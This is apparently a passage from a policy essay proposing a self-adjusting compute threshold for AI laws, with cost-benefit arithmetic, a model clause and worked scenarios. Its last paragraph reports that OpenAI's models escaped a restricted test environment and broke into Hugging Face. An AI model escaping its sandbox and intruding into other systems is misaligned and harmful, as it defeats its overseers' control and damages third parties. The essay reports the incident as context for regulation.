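The cost of the rule matters too. Let $q$ be the chance that a rule has stopped doing any good, $B$ its yearly benefit if it still works, and $C$ what it costs firms each year. If legislators do nothing, keeping the rule is better than losing it when:

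$$(1-q)\,B > C$$

Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year on safety plans and incident reports, so $C$ is $50 million. If a working rule cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand, $B$ is $100 million. The rule should stay if it has at least an even chance of working. A cap on research computing might cost developers $10 billion a year. Even if it were certain to work, it would have to cut the yearly chance of the same disaster by at least ten percentage points to be worth keeping.

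These figures are invented, and supporters of SB 27 fear disasters much worse than $100 billion, which would greatly raise $B$. Still, the figures suggest why a legislature might make reporting duties permanent and give an expensive cap an expiry date. Neither treatment suits compute thresholds well. If a threshold expired, the duties that depend on it would lapse too, and if it stayed fixed, it would gradually cover a different set of models than intended. It would be better for the threshold to keep adjusting even when nobody acts.

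### A model clause for a compute threshold

A legislature might write a threshold with that default as follows. The clause is written for a law like California's that places duties on the developers of the most capable models.

1. **Purpose.** The threshold covers every new model that can do what a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP could do on 1 January 2027.
2. **Assumptions.** The compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, with estimates ranging from twofold to fourfold. The drafters publish their data and the calculation.
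3. **Dated number.** The threshold is $10^{26}$ FLOP from 1 January 2027. Each model is subject to the number in force on the day its training began.
4. **Review date.** By 1 November each year, a reviewer publishes a new estimate and recommends a number. The agency's decision takes effect on 1 January.
5. **Reviewer.** An independent panel can demand compute figures and test results from anyone who trains a model above a tenth of the threshold, or who builds a new model from one that the law covers.
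6. **Bounds.** The agency may multiply or divide the number by up to four in a year, and must keep it between $10^{25}$ and $10^{27}$. Only the legislature can go further.
7. **Emergency route.** The agency may designate a single dangerous model immediately, whatever its training compute. The designation ends after 90 days unless the panel confirms it.
8. **Default.** If the agency makes no decision by 1 January, the number halves, but never below $10^{25}$.

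The purpose comes first because it determines whether the number should rise or fall. This clause tracks a fixed level of capability, so its number falls.

Publishing the calculation behind a threshold lets later officials repeat it with new data, which GAO could not do for the 0.75 limit on computer exports. The review panel also needs data on models below the threshold, because data on covered models cannot reveal the ones the law misses. The EU's Scientific Panel could do this review. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts in June 2026, and their work includes classifying models, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

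The default uses the slowest estimate of progress, so a number that nobody updates is less likely to fall too far. Under SB 53, a company that wants to keep the current number only has to prevent a revision, but under this clause it has to persuade the agency to make a decision and publish reasons.

### Two years under the clause

The drafters assumed that better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. On that assumption, the table compares a frozen threshold with the model clause, first if the agency never acts and then if it follows its panel's advice.

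| In force from | Frozen number | Clause, agency never acts | Clause, agency acts every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| January 2028 | $10^{26}$ | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| January 2029 | $10^{26}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

In January 2028 a medium-sized company starts to train a model with $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The model will be as capable as one trained with $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP was when the law took effect, so the legislature meant to cover it. The frozen threshold misses it and the neglected clause narrowly misses it, but the reviewed clause covers it.

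A year later another company trains a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, equivalent to $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at the start. Both versions of the clause now cover it, but the frozen number still does not. After two years the frozen number is nine times too high for its purpose, and the neglected clause's threshold is 2.25 times too high.

Neither version would cover a model that somebody used $10^{24}$ FLOP to distill from a larger one. The panel could still demand its test results, because the developer built it from a covered model, and the agency could then use the emergency route. This depends on someone noticing the model, so the clause only partly solves the problem of distillation.

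The drafters could also overestimate how quickly algorithms will improve. If efficiency stopped improving in 2027 and the agency did nothing, the threshold would be four times too low by 2029 and would cover many harmless models. But the developers of those models would complain, and the agency could restore the threshold to $10^{26}$ in a single year.

The clause itself would soon need revising. A third review would produce a threshold of about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$, which is below the agency's lower bound. By then, models that anyone can download may well do what the leading ones could do in 2027, so applying the rule to one more model might protect nobody. The legislature would have to decide whether to move the baseline date or extend the bounds. Until it did, the threshold would stay at the lower bound and developers would still have to comply.

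The number of covered developers could also grow quickly. Epoch AI had counted 33 models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP by mid-2025. A revenue condition like California's would exempt most small companies, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model unless the agency designated it.

### What frequent change costs

Developers plan training runs months ahead, and a threshold that changes every year makes their duties harder to predict. Bertuzzi presents the EU threshold as a test of how well adaptability and legal predictability fit together. The model clause reduces the conflict between the two by applying the threshold in force when training began, so a January change does not affect runs already under way. It also gives two months' notice of changes. At threefold progress a year, the appropriate threshold falls by about a sixth over 60 days, which is a tolerable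 error.

A fixed numerical threshold isn't fully predictable either. European developers have known since 2025 that the threshold would probably change, but not when or in which direction. Companies that prepared for the high-risk rules got their final answer in the week before the deadline.

Lobbying is a more serious problem, because firms have a reason to press an agency every year if it can change a number every year. In Europe, lobbying began well before the Commission had proposed anything. Governments also lobbied on behalf of companies in their own countries. Published calculations make it easier to see when an agency has ignored its own evidence, and the bounds limit how much lobbying can change the number in one year. Neither stops firms from trying to win over the panel, whose members may well come from the industry or hope to work there.

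Agencies also need enough staff to do this work. The AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises. After the summer's hacking incidents, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

An outdated threshold also takes up staff time. Suppose 25 developers a year contest their classification because the threshold is too low for its purpose, and each case occupies two officials for a month. Those cases would take 50 months of staff time a year, equal to about four full-time officials, or a tenth of the unit. A yearly review by five officials over three months would take 15. The real figures could be quite different, but an agency may lack the time to revise a threshold partly because it is handling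 disputes over it.

Staff turnover is another reason to write everything down. Members of the EU's Scientific Panel serve for two years, so many of the people who recorded the assumptions behind a number could be gone by its second review.

Finally, a revision clause covers only the numbers it names. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so when OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the Commission could enforce the Act against the company. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission can change the $10^{25}$ threshold by delegated act, but only a new law can remove the testing exemption.
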